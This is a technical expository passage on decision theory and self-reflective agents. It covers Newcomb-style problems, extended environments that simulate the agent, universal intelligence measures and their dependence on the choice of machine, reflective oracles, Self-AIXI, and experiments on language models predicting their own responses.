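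This argument requires the copy to care about the real agent's reward. If the copy wanted reward only for itself, its choice would not affect anything it wanted, so the agent would push in case it was real. The argument also requires the two situations to look alike. If simulated buttons were a different colour, the best policy would be to push only the real ones.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far this reasoning supports the ex ante optimal policy, the one with the highest expected utility before the problem begins. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or the predictor's simulation expects to gain ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 by taking one box instead of two. They suggest that the agent might reason this way even if the predictor runs no simulation,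 because it should identify with anything certain to act as it does. The agent would need that step with Omega, since Nesov doesn't specify how Omega makes its predictions, but not in Tempting Button, where the copy exists.

The result depends on how the agent assigns these probabilities. For example, a predictor that simulates the agent half the time and otherwise guesses at random is right 75% of the time. Cooper and colleagues mostly use generalised thirding, which assigns probabilities in proportion to the expected number of copies in each position. Under this rule, the agent has a ⅓ chance of being the simulation. A rival rule, halfing, makes it ¼. If the opaque box can contain $2,500 instead of a million, taking one box earns $1,875 on average and taking both earns $1,625. An agent that uses thirding expects to gain about $167 by taking one box, so it makes the better choice, while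 an agent that uses halfing expects to lose $125 by doing so and takes both.

### When causal reasoning finds the best policy

Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal decision theorist with suitable beliefs about which copy it is can always ratify the ex ante optimal policy, provided that the rest of the world's response to the agent's policy is differentiable everywhere. They extend the result to agents with several possible observations, such as rooms with and without buttons.

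But the agent may also ratify worse policies. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who reasons much as she does but must choose twice, without remembering the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. For one way in which Theodora's behaviour might depend on Dorothea's, Dorothea can ratify three policies:

| Probability of cooperating | Dorothea's expected utility |
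|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last of these policies is the best available, and the middle one is the worst. An agent that reasons causally can ratify both, because a small change to either makes almost no difference. In Tempting Button, pushing has an expected effect of −1 under every policy, so the agent can ratify only the policy of never pushing.

The approach fails when the environment responds abruptly to small changes in the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues describe a demon that poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine is worth −100 and not drinking is worth 0, so the best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy also expects the wine to be good. If it is the real agent, it would gain by drinking. If it is part of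 the demon's prediction, its choice doesn't matter, because it expects the real agent not to drink. It therefore prefers to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no reasonable beliefs about which copy it is would change this. An environment can't respond this abruptly if its response depends only on the actions of a fixed number of copies, each making its own random choices, because those actions can't distinguish a policy of never drinking from one of almost never drinking.

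A second problem arises when copies can't randomise independently. A predictor simulates an agent choosing between two boxes, then puts $3 in the box the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. The agent can then pay $1 to take one box. If the agent and its simulation randomise independently, taking a random box earns $0.50 on average. If they can't, the agent always takes the same box as its simulation and loses $1, so the best policy is to take neither. But an agent that expects to take neither thinks each box has an even chance of holding $3, so it pays $1 to take one. This problem could affect actual programs, because Alexander and colleagues' method works only if identically trained copies of an agent act identically within one run.

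### Whether the environment merely rewards irrationality

Some philosophers deny that the winning behaviour is rational. *On Functional Decision Theory* defends taking both boxes as the rational choice in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can see what is in them. Taking both guarantees $1,000 more than taking one, although almost everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and most people who take both leave with $1,000. The essay argues against Yudkowsky and Soares, who judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

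The same objection applies to Tempting Button, where an agent in a room without a button is rewarded for a trait it has and not for anything it does there. An environment could reward any trait this way, including a foolish one, so a high reward doesn't by itself make the trait rational.

People who would pay Omega answer that they are judging a disposition, not a single act. One comment under Nesov's post argues that before you know how the coin landed, you should want to be the sort of person who pays, and that this requires you to pay when Omega asks. The argument is open to doubt for people, who can have a disposition and fail to act on it once. But an agent defined as a function from histories to actions can't have a policy of never pushing and also push this one button, because its action here is part of the policy.

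The agent therefore can't collect the rewards for never pushing and take the +1 as well. A causal decision theorist can accept this, and agree that never pushing is the best policy, but still maintain that each refusal is a bad act that the policy requires. Alexander and colleagues write that formalising Newcomb's problem as an NDP or an extended environment makes it clear that the optimal strategy is to take one box. They are right about the policy, but both formalisms score whole policies by their total reward, so neither formalism can settle whether that is the right way to judge an act.

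The disagreement matters less to someone writing the agent's program. A comment under Wei Dai's post suggests that an AI should return whatever its creator would have listed in a table of the best output for every input. In Tempting Button, even a creator who accepted causal decision theory would write "don't push" next to every button, because the choice of program affects every later simulation. Cooper and colleagues note that the theories can still disagree if the prediction is based on something already fixed, such as a person's DNA at birth. A causal decision theorist then has no reason to commit to one-boxing, even years in advance.

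*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes treating such cases as cooperation with one's past self rather than as part of decision theory. Someone could then pay Omega without denying that keeping the $100 is the better act considered alone. The proposal fits the counterfactual mugging awkwardly, because your past self had never heard of Omega and so could not have asked you to pay.

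## Scoring self-reflection over all environments

In Tempting Button, an agent that never pushes the button earns more than one that always does, whether or not its refusals are rational. The measure of self-reflection that Alexander and colleagues propose is also based only on reward. It adds up an agent's rewards across all suitable extended environments, just as an earlier measure of general intelligence adds up rewards across ordinary ones.

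### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn this into a number by summing over all computable ordinary environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings of that length look random, and each needs a program about as long as itself to print it.

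There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit needed to describe it, so an environment that needs 20 bits has 1/1,024 of the weight of one that needs 10.

Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers and continues with 58. If simple environments have more weight, agents that look for simple patterns will score better on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

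The weights must also have a finite sum. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, so if every string were a program, the programs of each length would have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths would be infinite. Legg and Hutter therefore use a prefix-free machine, on which no program is the beginning of another and the total weight is at most 1. For example, if the single bit 0 is a program, every other program must start with 1, and those programs have a total weight of at most ½.

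Capping the total reward at 1 lets Legg and Hutter avoid using a discount factor. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 plans only about 20 turns ahead, and some tasks will always need a longer horizon. In one of their sample environments, the agent moves up or down, and on turn k it receives a reward of 2^(−k) if its action differs from its previous one. These rewards add up to less than 1 however long it plays. A learner that records only which action earned the most reward after each observation can't learn to alternate, but one that also records its last two actions can.

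A chess program such as Deep Blue would have a very low Υ because it can do nothing in most environments. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no program can compute, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weights each by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

### Adding environments that simulate the agent

Legg and Hutter's formula needs only a total reward for each pair of agent and environment, and extended environments provide one too. Alexander and colleagues therefore define *universal self-reflection intelligence* with the same formula,

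Υ_ext(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

but sum over all well-behaved computable extended environments. The definition has four conditions:

| Condition | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The agent is computable | The environment can receive the agent as a program |
| One program computes the environment's percepts from the history and any program for the agent | The environment has a shortest program, and its percepts depend only on what the agent does |
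| The total reward converges for every computable agent | There is a number to put into the sum |
| That total is between −1 and 1 | No environment can outweigh the others just by having bigger rewards |

Because of the first condition, AIXI has no Υ_ext. Alexander and colleagues say they could include agents like it by using more powerful theoretical machines, but they choose the simpler mathematics.

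The second condition excludes environments that reward an agent for running quickly. An environment that runs the agent's program and uses only the resulting actions meets the condition automatically. K(μ) counts only the bits in the environment's own program, so an environment can run a very complicated agent and still be simple.

The third condition matters because extended environments can give negative rewards as well as positive ones. In Legg and Hutter's version, rewards are never negative, so a sum that stays below 1 must converge. An extended environment could alternate between +1 and −1 forever, and the running total would never converge.

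The library's environments don't meet these conditions without modification. In Ignore Rewards, an agent that always takes the same action earns +1 every turn, so its total reward is infinite. Alexander and colleagues suggest discounting rewards to solve this. For example, we could multiply the reward for the nth action by 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹. These factors add up to 1, so the total stays between −1 and 1.

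The choice of discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose we multiply the nth reward in Tempting Button by 2^(−n) instead, and the first room has a button. An agent that never pushes loses ½ at once, and all later rewards together can't bring its total above 0. An agent that always pushes gets the opposite rewards, so its total can't fall below 0. With slower discounting, later rooms matter more, and never pushing scores higher than always pushing. Υ_ext includes both versions of Tempting Button, each weighted by the length of its program.

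### Does a high score require self-reflection?

Alexander and colleagues argue informally that it does. Their argument has these steps:

1. In extended environments, rewards and observations can depend on the agent's hypothetical actions.
2. To do well in an environment, an agent usually has to pay attention to whatever its rewards and observations depend on.
3. So to do well on average across extended environments, an agent has to pay attention to its own hypothetical actions, which is self-reflection.
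4. Υ_ext measures how well an agent does on average across extended environments.
5. So a high Υ_ext requires self-reflection.

Steps 1 and 4 follow from the definitions. The argument depends on step 2, and on whether the exceptions that "usually" allows are rare enough for step 3 to follow.

The agent that always takes the same action is an obvious exception. It ignores all its input, so it could hardly be less self-reflective, yet it gets full marks in Ignore Rewards and Reverse History. If its action isn't "push", it also beats all four standard learners in Tempting Button.

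A few such cases don't refute the argument, which is about an average over infinitely many environments. But they are a bigger problem than they would be in an ordinary average, because an agent is most likely to succeed by luck in simple environments, which get the most weight.

Alexander and Hutter's result is a partial reply because an agent that ignores rewards scores 0 when each environment and its mirror image have equal weight. They get equal weights by building a machine in which every program starts with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program normally. After NEG, it reverses the sign of every reward, both in the history that the program receives and in the percept that it returns. The keywords have the same length, so the shortest programs for an environment and its mirror image do too.

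The proof covers only ordinary environments, but it seems to carry over to extended environments if the mirror image also reverses the rewards in every history it gives to the copy. The mirror image of Ignore Rewards then gives −1 when the agent does what it would have done without rewards, and +1 otherwise.

This takes away the constant agent's advantage, but an agent can do well in both versions without self-reflection. Suppose it takes action a until it first receives a negative reward, then takes action b forever. Its copy sees only rewards of 0, so it always takes a. In Ignore Rewards, the agent and its copy both take a on every turn. In the mirror image, the agent gets −1 on the first turn, switches to b, and gets +1 from then on. With the 0.99 discounting above, the totals are:

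| Agent | Ignore Rewards | Mirror image | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes a | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Takes a until punished, then b | 1 | 0.98 | 1.98 |

The second agent responds to rewards but never considers what it would do in other circumstances. Equal weights therefore show that an agent must respond to rewards to score well, but not whether it must also consider hypothetical actions. Proving that it must would require showing that no simple rule like the second agent's does well in environments carrying most of the total weight. Alexander and colleagues don't attempt such a proof, and their informal definition of self-reflection would make it hard to state.

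### Measuring a process by its results

Legg and Hutter faced a related objection from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that passes for intelligent by looking up its answers in a gigantic table. They replied that they don't care whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

Alexander and colleagues can't simply repeat this reply, because they define a self-reflective agent by what it bases its actions on. Two programs that compute the same function from histories to actions get the same Υ_ext, even if one works out what it would do elsewhere and the other finds the same actions in some other way. If self-reflection were instead defined as a high Υ_ext, an agent with a high score would be self-reflective by definition, but we would learn nothing about how it chooses its actions.

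Very low scores have a similar problem, because an agent that judges every statement about itself wrongly in Self Recognition gets the lowest possible reward but needs as much self-knowledge as one that judges every statement correctly. Alexander and Hutter discuss the same problem for intelligence, with the example of someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false IQ test. They consider the absolute value of the score an equally valid measure, which captures how consistently an agent reaches either extreme.

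### Ordinary environments are in the sum too

Υ_ext also counts ordinary environments. An ordinary environment's program needs only a few extra bits to accept the agent's code and ignore it, so the environment keeps much of its weight. An agent can therefore raise its score by getting better at ordinary tasks. For example, an agent that earned 0.30 from ordinary environments and 0.05 from the rest would score higher than one that earned 0.10 and 0.15, even though the second did three times as well where hypothetical actions matter.

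Alexander and colleagues describe Υ_ext as a measure of universal intelligence with self-reflection, so they may accept this mixture. Leaving the ordinary environments out of the sum wouldn't isolate self-reflection. For example, an environment that combines a game of chess with a reward of one millionth for some hypothetical action would stay in the sum, even though nearly all of its reward would be for playing chess.

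Comparing traditionally equivalent agents avoids the problem, since they earn the same reward in every ordinary environment. Any difference between their scores must come from environments that simulate them. However, these agents act differently only on impossible histories, and Tempting Button runs its copy of the agent only on possible ones. Both agents would therefore earn the same reward there, and the comparison would not measure the kind of self-reflection that Tempting Button requires.

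### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K(μ) depends on the choice of universal machine, a machine that can run any program. If machine A can simulate machine B using c extra bits, switching from B to A lengthens the shortest program for any environment by at most c bits. This limit on how much the weights can change is loose, since even 10 extra bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if we choose among simple machines.

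Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of machine can change an agent's score. They scale rewards so that scores lie between 0 and 1. Let a₁ be the first action of an AIXI agent that has the highest possible score on one machine. Some environment gives the lowest reward forever if the agent starts with a₁, and the highest reward forever if it starts with anything else. This environment is computable, so another machine gives it 99% of the weight. On that machine, the AIXI agent scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

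They also prove that for any computable policy, even "do nothing", there is a machine on which it scores almost as high as any agent can. This machine puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy and gives no further reward once the agent deviates.

These results apply to Υ, but Υ_ext is just as easy to manipulate. Alexander and colleagues used such a weighting to give different scores to traditionally equivalent agents. They accept that the machine can also affect whether a change to an agent raises its Υ_ext.

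Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but report that nobody has satisfactorily defined a natural machine to use instead. We could require the chosen machine and some standard machine to simulate each other with short programs, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

Alexander and Hutter's symmetry condition rules out some machines. On a symmetric machine, "do nothing" scores exactly 0 in the ordinary measure, so no choice of weights can bring it close to 1. But their method can make any prefix-free machine symmetric, including one designed to favour a particular agent. An agent that starts with the right action and also responds to rewards could still get nearly all of its score from one environment and its mirror image.

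Alexander and Hutter also suggest that this dependence might be useful, because there are many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, one could choose a machine on which chess environments have short programs. By the same reasoning, a machine with a very short instruction for running the agent would give more weight to environments that use hypothetical actions. This would reduce the share of ordinary environments in Υ_ext, but the score would partly depend on how much the person choosing the machine wants self-reflection to count.

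### Estimating a score that no program can compute

Even after choosing a machine, we can't calculate Υ_ext. The sum has infinitely many terms, and no program can compute K(μ) for every environment.

For some machines, no program can compute whether each agent's score in the ordinary measure is positive or negative. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that first gives a reward of 0.01 and lets the agent enter a computer program. If the agent enters one, it loses 0.51, and it later gets 1 if the program ever stops running. Its total is 0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if it doesn't. Suppose this environment and its mirror image have nearly all the weight, and an agent enters a given program in the first and nothing in the second. Its score is positive only if the program stops. A program that could compute the sign of every agent's score could therefore solve the halting problem,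 which Alan Turing proved no program can do.

Legg and Hutter propose approximating the ordinary measure by testing an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and weighting the results by complexity. To make the complexity computable, they suggest replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a practical test, and Alexander and colleagues say that the same technique could approximate Υ_ext.

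A tester would still need to make sure that the sampled environments qualify, and can't check them against every computable agent. The tester could instead generate only environments that run the agent without inspecting its code, and discount their rewards so that the total stays between −1 and 1. The tester must also be able to run copies of the agent. This is easy with a program's source code but impossible with a person, so nobody could give a person the extended test, although Legg and Hutter intended Υ to apply to people as well as machines.

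### Using copies to test social intelligence

Environments that run copies of the agent might also help measure social intelligence. In *Extended subdomains* (2022), Alexander takes up José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's observation that tests like Legg and Hutter's hardly measure it. A social test needs other intelligent characters, and a program that contains one must be long. Suppose a game takes 10,000 bits and an intelligent partner takes another 1,000,000. Together they have a weight of about 2^(−1,010,000), which is practically zero. Random sampling doesn't help, because a randomly generated character will almost never be intelligent.

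An extended environment can use the agent itself as the other character. The agent then supplies that character's program, so the environment needs only about 10,000 bits.

Alexander states this in general form as the Deparametrization Theorem. Let F be a program that takes any agent a and produces a test F(a), such as "play this game with a as your partner". Then there is a single extended test F*, about as complex as F, in which every agent a performs exactly as it would in F(a).

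To prove this, let F* be a program that applies F to the agent under test and then behaves like the resulting test. F* is only a few instructions longer than F. When the agent is a, F* gives the same output as F(a) for every input. Alexander assumes that an agent's performance depends only on what the agent and the test compute, not on how they are written, so a performs equally well in F* and F(a).

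The theorem replaces infinitely many tests with one, but that test pairs each agent only with itself, so it doesn't measure how well the agent would play with others. Alexander calls this a partial solution, and argues that it is at least fair to very different kinds of agent. Judging a Martian by how well it raises a human baby would be arbitrary, but we could judge Martians and humans by how well they raise babies of their own kind.

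His worked example is rock-paper-scissors against a copy of the agent. Each player sees the other's previous move and chooses its next one. The environment then trains the copy twice on the result, using the opposite of the agent's reward, while the agent trains once. The program takes about 10 to 20 lines.

Without the extra training, a semi-deterministic agent and its copy would see the same things, make the same moves and draw every game. The extra training makes them diverge, but perhaps not by much. Suppose a simple Q-learner has a learning rate of 0.5 and gives no weight to future rewards. If it loses with rock, its Q-value for rock falls from 0 to −0.5. The copy trains twice on the same loss, and its value falls to −0.75. This is the same as training once with a learning rate of 0.75, so the copy is a faster version of the same learner. Training doesn't affect an agent that always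 plays rock, so that agent still draws every game.

Alexander argues that playing against one's own copy could be social, because agents learn and much of what we call personality may come from experience. An environment could train a copy on 50 years of random stimuli before a game of chess, and a humanlike agent might not recognise its opponent as a copy. An environment could also contain a community of copies, each with different training.

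This is a good reply for agents that change a lot as they learn. But every copy has the same learning program, so an agent whose program can't produce a bluff will never face an opponent that bluffs. The agent can also predict a copy by working out what it would itself do after different training. That is self-reflection, so success may show that an agent understands itself rather than others. Alexander suggests that restricting Υ_ext to social environments would give a formal measure of social intelligence, but says he doesn't know how to do this.

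## How an agent can find out what it would do

An extended environment runs a copy of an agent to determine what the agent would do. An agent with access to its own program could do the same, but whether this works depends on which history the agent gives the copy.

### When self-simulation ends

A program that chooses its action after a history h by first running itself on h never returns an action, so it isn't an agent. The copy it runs has the same program and the same input, so it also begins by running itself on h, and so does every later copy.

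A predictor that analysed the program without running it might avoid the loop, but an agent that receives the prediction could still make it wrong. Suppose the agent has two actions and always takes the one the predictor doesn't name. Every prediction it receives is then wrong, however good the predictor is. An onlooker could still forecast the agent's action by working out the prediction and reversing it, as long as the agent never sees the onlooker's forecast.

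Both problems arise because the agent is trying to find out what it would do after its present history. Most of the environments described earlier depend on what it would do after a different history, and in those environments self-simulation can end. For example, Ignore Rewards gives a higher reward to an agent that acts as it would if all its rewards had been 0. An agent can check whether its history contains any nonzero reward. If it does, the agent sets all the rewards to 0, runs a copy of itself on the result and takes the action the copy returns. If it doesn't, the agent applies some simple rule. The copy's history contains only zero rewards, so the copy applies the rule immediately.

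A different history isn't always enough, as the same method shows in other environments:

| Environment | History the agent gives its copy | Does self-simulation end? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore Rewards | The same turns with all rewards at 0 | Yes, after one call |
| Limited Memory | The last n turns only | Yes, after one call |
| Reverse History | The same turns in reverse | No, because the copy reverses them back |
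| False Memories | The same turns with extra ones in front | No, because the history keeps growing |

Self-simulation always ends if we can assign each history a size, a non-negative whole number, so that each call uses a smaller history than the call before it. In Ignore Rewards, the size can be the number of nonzero rewards in the history. In Reverse History, it can be the history's position in a fixed list of all histories, if the agent runs itself on the reversed history only when the reversed history comes earlier in the list.

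Even a process that ends can take too long. Suppose an agent runs itself on every earlier stage of its history before it acts. Its copies do the same, so the number of runs doubles each turn and reaches 536,870,912 on turn 30. If the agent stores each result and reuses it, it needs only 30 runs. The reality check, which compares an agent's past actions with those it would have taken, also uses only earlier stages, so it ends too.

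### A wrapper that supplies one hypothetical action

Alexander and Pedersen use self-simulation in the games mentioned earlier, where a designer trains computer-controlled characters to act as if they couldn't see a certain player. They call such a player pseudo-visible. The training environment draws the scene without the player and then paints the player on top, so it has both pictures. If a character's action differs from the one it would take if shown the picture without the player, the environment subtracts a penalty q from the character's reward.

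The size of q determines when a character stops pretending. Suppose a guard loses 50 if the player steals a treasure, and can always prevent the theft by reacting for one turn. The guard loses q by reacting, and loses on average 50 times the probability of a theft by ignoring the player.

| Player's distance | Chance of theft if ignored | Expected loss | q = 2 | q = 20 | q = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
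| 10 steps | 1% | 0.5 | Ignore | Ignore | Ignore |
| 5 steps | 10% | 5 | React | Ignore | Ignore |
| 1 step | 60% | 30 | React | React | Ignore |

To learn this trade-off, the guard has to work out when it will have to pay q, which depends on what it would do if the player weren't there. Alexander and Pedersen suspect that existing learning agents would have trouble with this, because they know of none that asks itself such questions. Their solution is a wrapper, a program that surrounds an existing agent A and adds a label to each observation before A sees it. It works like this:

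1. If the observation contains no pseudo-visible player, the wrapper labels it −1, which isn't a valid action.
2. If there is such a player, the wrapper erases the player from the observation and labels the erased version −1.
3. It runs A's action rule on the erased version and records the action.
4. It labels the original observation with that action.
5. A chooses its real action from the labelled observation.
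6. When the reward arrives, the wrapper trains A on labelled observations too.

A guard that would walk left on an empty patrol therefore sees the player together with the label "left". It can learn that it loses q whenever its action differs from the label, which is a much simpler pattern than before.

The wrapper halts because an erased observation contains no pseudo-visible player, so labelling one stops at step 1. The label is correct for the whole wrapped agent, not only for A, because if that agent received the erased observation, the wrapper would label it −1 and pass it to A, as in step 3. The guard can do the opposite of its label without making the label false, because the label describes what the guard would do in a different situation.

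Running an agent's action rule to find out what the agent would do can change what the rule returns next. For example, the rule might use a pseudo-random number generator that advances with every call, so an extra call would alter the agent's later actions. Alexander and Pedersen recommend giving each agent its own generator and advancing it only during training.

The designer could instead have the environment label its observations with the agent's hypothetical actions. The unwrapped agent A would then take the same actions and get the same rewards as the wrapped agent does in the original environment (Alexander and Pedersen's Proposition 12). For an exact match, the environment would have to refresh a label if A learns something between seeing an observation and acting on it, since the wrapper does. Nobody could therefore tell from the actions and rewards whether the agent had worked out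 its hypothetical actions or received them from outside. Alexander and Pedersen think this version may be easier to build at present, but they prefer the wrapper because they see the lack of self-reflection as a shortcoming of the agent.

Alexander and Pedersen argue only informally that the wrapper improves performance. They imagine an environment that labels observations with random actions and penalises the agent for not following them. An agent that learns well in ordinary environments should cope with this one, and labels that come from the agent's own policy should be no harder to follow than random ones. They report no experiment and don't know how to turn the argument into a theorem, partly because A might already be self-reflective, in which case the wrapper might add nothing. One weakness is that random labels follow a fixed rule, while the agent's own labels change as it learns.

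The wrapper would also be less useful in Tempting Button. It could label each room without a button with what the agent would do if there were one, so a reward of −1 would no longer look like noise. But if a value-based learner settled on a policy, it would still settle on pushing the button. In the guard's case, the agent can avoid the penalty by changing what it actually does, but in Tempting Button it would have to change what it would do in rooms with a button. Knowing that hypothetical action doesn't cause the learning rule to change it.

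The wrapper covers only one question, which the designer chooses, and erasing a player from a picture may not capture what "if the player were invisible" means. Alexander and Pedersen describe soldiers who might learn to signal: one would point at the player and be penalized, and the others could then open fire without penalty, because the pointing soldier is still in the picture after the player is erased.

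### Reflective oracles

An agent might instead consult a source that can answer questions about any program, including the agent itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) shows how random answers let such a source avoid contradiction, even when the question is about a program that does the opposite of whatever the source predicts.

The agents use a reflective oracle, a theoretical device that takes a program T, an input x and a number p, and answers whether T outputs 1 on x with a probability above p. T may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability of outputting 1 is above p, and no if the probability of outputting 0 is above 1 − p. If the probability of outputting 1 is exactly p, or if T might run forever, the oracle may have some freedom to answer either way or at random.

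A contrary program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with a probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes 70% of the time, the program outputs 1 only 30% of the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. But if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, and the answer should have been yes. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half of the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½, and the oracle is allowed to answer at random when the probability equals the threshold in the question.

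If a program asks the same question and does what the oracle predicts, three solutions are consistent with what the program does: the oracle can always answer yes, always answer no, or give each answer half of the time. Different reflective oracles can therefore give this program different answers, and its behaviour depends on which one it consults. This means that a reflective oracle doesn't always report a fact that was settled in advance.

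No program can compute a reflective oracle. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that approach the correct answers, though it never shows how close they are. At stage k, their algorithm tries answers to the first k questions, with probabilities in steps of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps and discards any set of answers that the results contradict. Some path through the remaining sets leads to a reflective oracle.

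They needed this device for a problem about agents that learn about one another. A Bayesian agent can learn to predict other agents if it gives their actual policies positive probability from the start, which game theorists call a grain of truth. But an agent's best response to its beliefs is often a policy that those beliefs exclude. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, suppose each possible policy is to cooperate until turn t or until the other player defects, and to defect from then on. The best response to uncertainty about t is another policy of this kind. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer one of the possible policies.

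Leike and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about the class. An agent following one of these policies can reason about agents as capable as itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, correct and extend the construction. They admit that the assumption that all players share one oracle is hard to justify. It is easier to accept when an agent is only predicting itself.

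### An agent that learns about itself by watching itself

AIXI, the uncomputable agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, plans by assuming that it will take the best action at every later step. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant called Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). It has beliefs about which policy it is following and updates them as it observes its own actions. To choose an action, it uses these beliefs to predict its later actions, predicts the environment's responses, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. This way, it doesn't need to search through all its possible plans. Wyeth and colleagues remark that people are in a similar position, since we may plan our future actions without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

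Suppose that in each round an agent can go left for a reward of 5, or go right into a room where it gets 10 for waiting and 2 for grabbing. The agent knows these rewards and looks one round ahead. AIXI goes right and waits. If Self-AIXI assigns a 50% probability to waiting, it expects an average reward of 6 from going right, so it does. In the room it compares 10 with 2 and waits, which raises the probability it assigns to waiting next time.

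But if the agent starts out thinking that it has only a 25% chance of waiting, it values going right at 4, so it goes left. If it learns nothing about what it would do in the room by going left, it will go left every time, and its false belief will keep it from finding out that it would wait. It could have found out by running a copy of itself in the room.

Occasional random actions would also get the agent into the room. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes adding them to Self-AIXI, and derives a guarantee that the resulting agent's performance eventually comes close to the best possible. It also claims that the original argument for Self-AIXI eventually matching AIXI's performance relies on unjustified assumptions.

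One of these assumptions is that the policies Self-AIXI considers include the one it is following, which is called a grain of truth about oneself. Wyeth and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide a class of policies with this property. They leave open a second technical condition in the original argument, and nobody has shown that condition to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

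They also find that in one formula in the original paper, Self-AIXI doesn't treat its latest action as evidence about its policy. This would make it a causal decision theorist for one step, and they think the formula was probably a mistake. In their own definition, the agent does update on its latest action, as an evidential decision theorist would.

Self-AIXI's beliefs about itself are separate from its beliefs about the environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that Self-AIXI therefore doesn't regard itself as part of the environment, even though it has a model of itself. In Tempting Button, learning that it tends to push the button would change Self-AIXI's forecast of its own actions, but wouldn't in itself change its forecast of the rewards in rooms without a button.

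### Asking language models what they would do

A language model also has hypothetical actions, which are the responses it would give to prompts it hasn't received. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict these responses. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete the sentence "Near the summits of Mount". They then gave it the sentence in a separate conversation and compared its response with its prediction. If it wrote "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u".

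The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, because otherwise a model could complete the sentence on the page and read off the second character. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may do something similar internally, first computing its response and then the property it was asked about. This process can end because the sentence is a simpler input than the question that contains it.

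Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy on types of prompt not included in this training rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model could improve like this by learning general facts about its behaviour from the examples, as any observer could. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour and compared the two models' predictions.

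| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one model being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

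In another experiment, researchers took a GPT-4o trained to predict its own behaviour and changed that behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If the model had only memorised facts about its earlier self, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour better.

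The ability was narrow. The models couldn't beat simple guessing when predicting the length of their response or the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues think such responses may be too long for a model to compute internally before it answers. The advantage over other models also disappeared when predicting whether a model would change its answer if the user asked "Are you sure?" or gave it a hint. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

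### What the comparison with another model can show

The comparison assumes that the second model could have learned whatever an outside observer can learn. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that two models may differ in their training data or in what they learn easily, which could make each better at predicting itself. Two people who grew up in the same town may finish each other's sentences better than a stranger could, without either of them looking inward. Similarly, a model might predict itself well because it is more similar to itself than to any other model.

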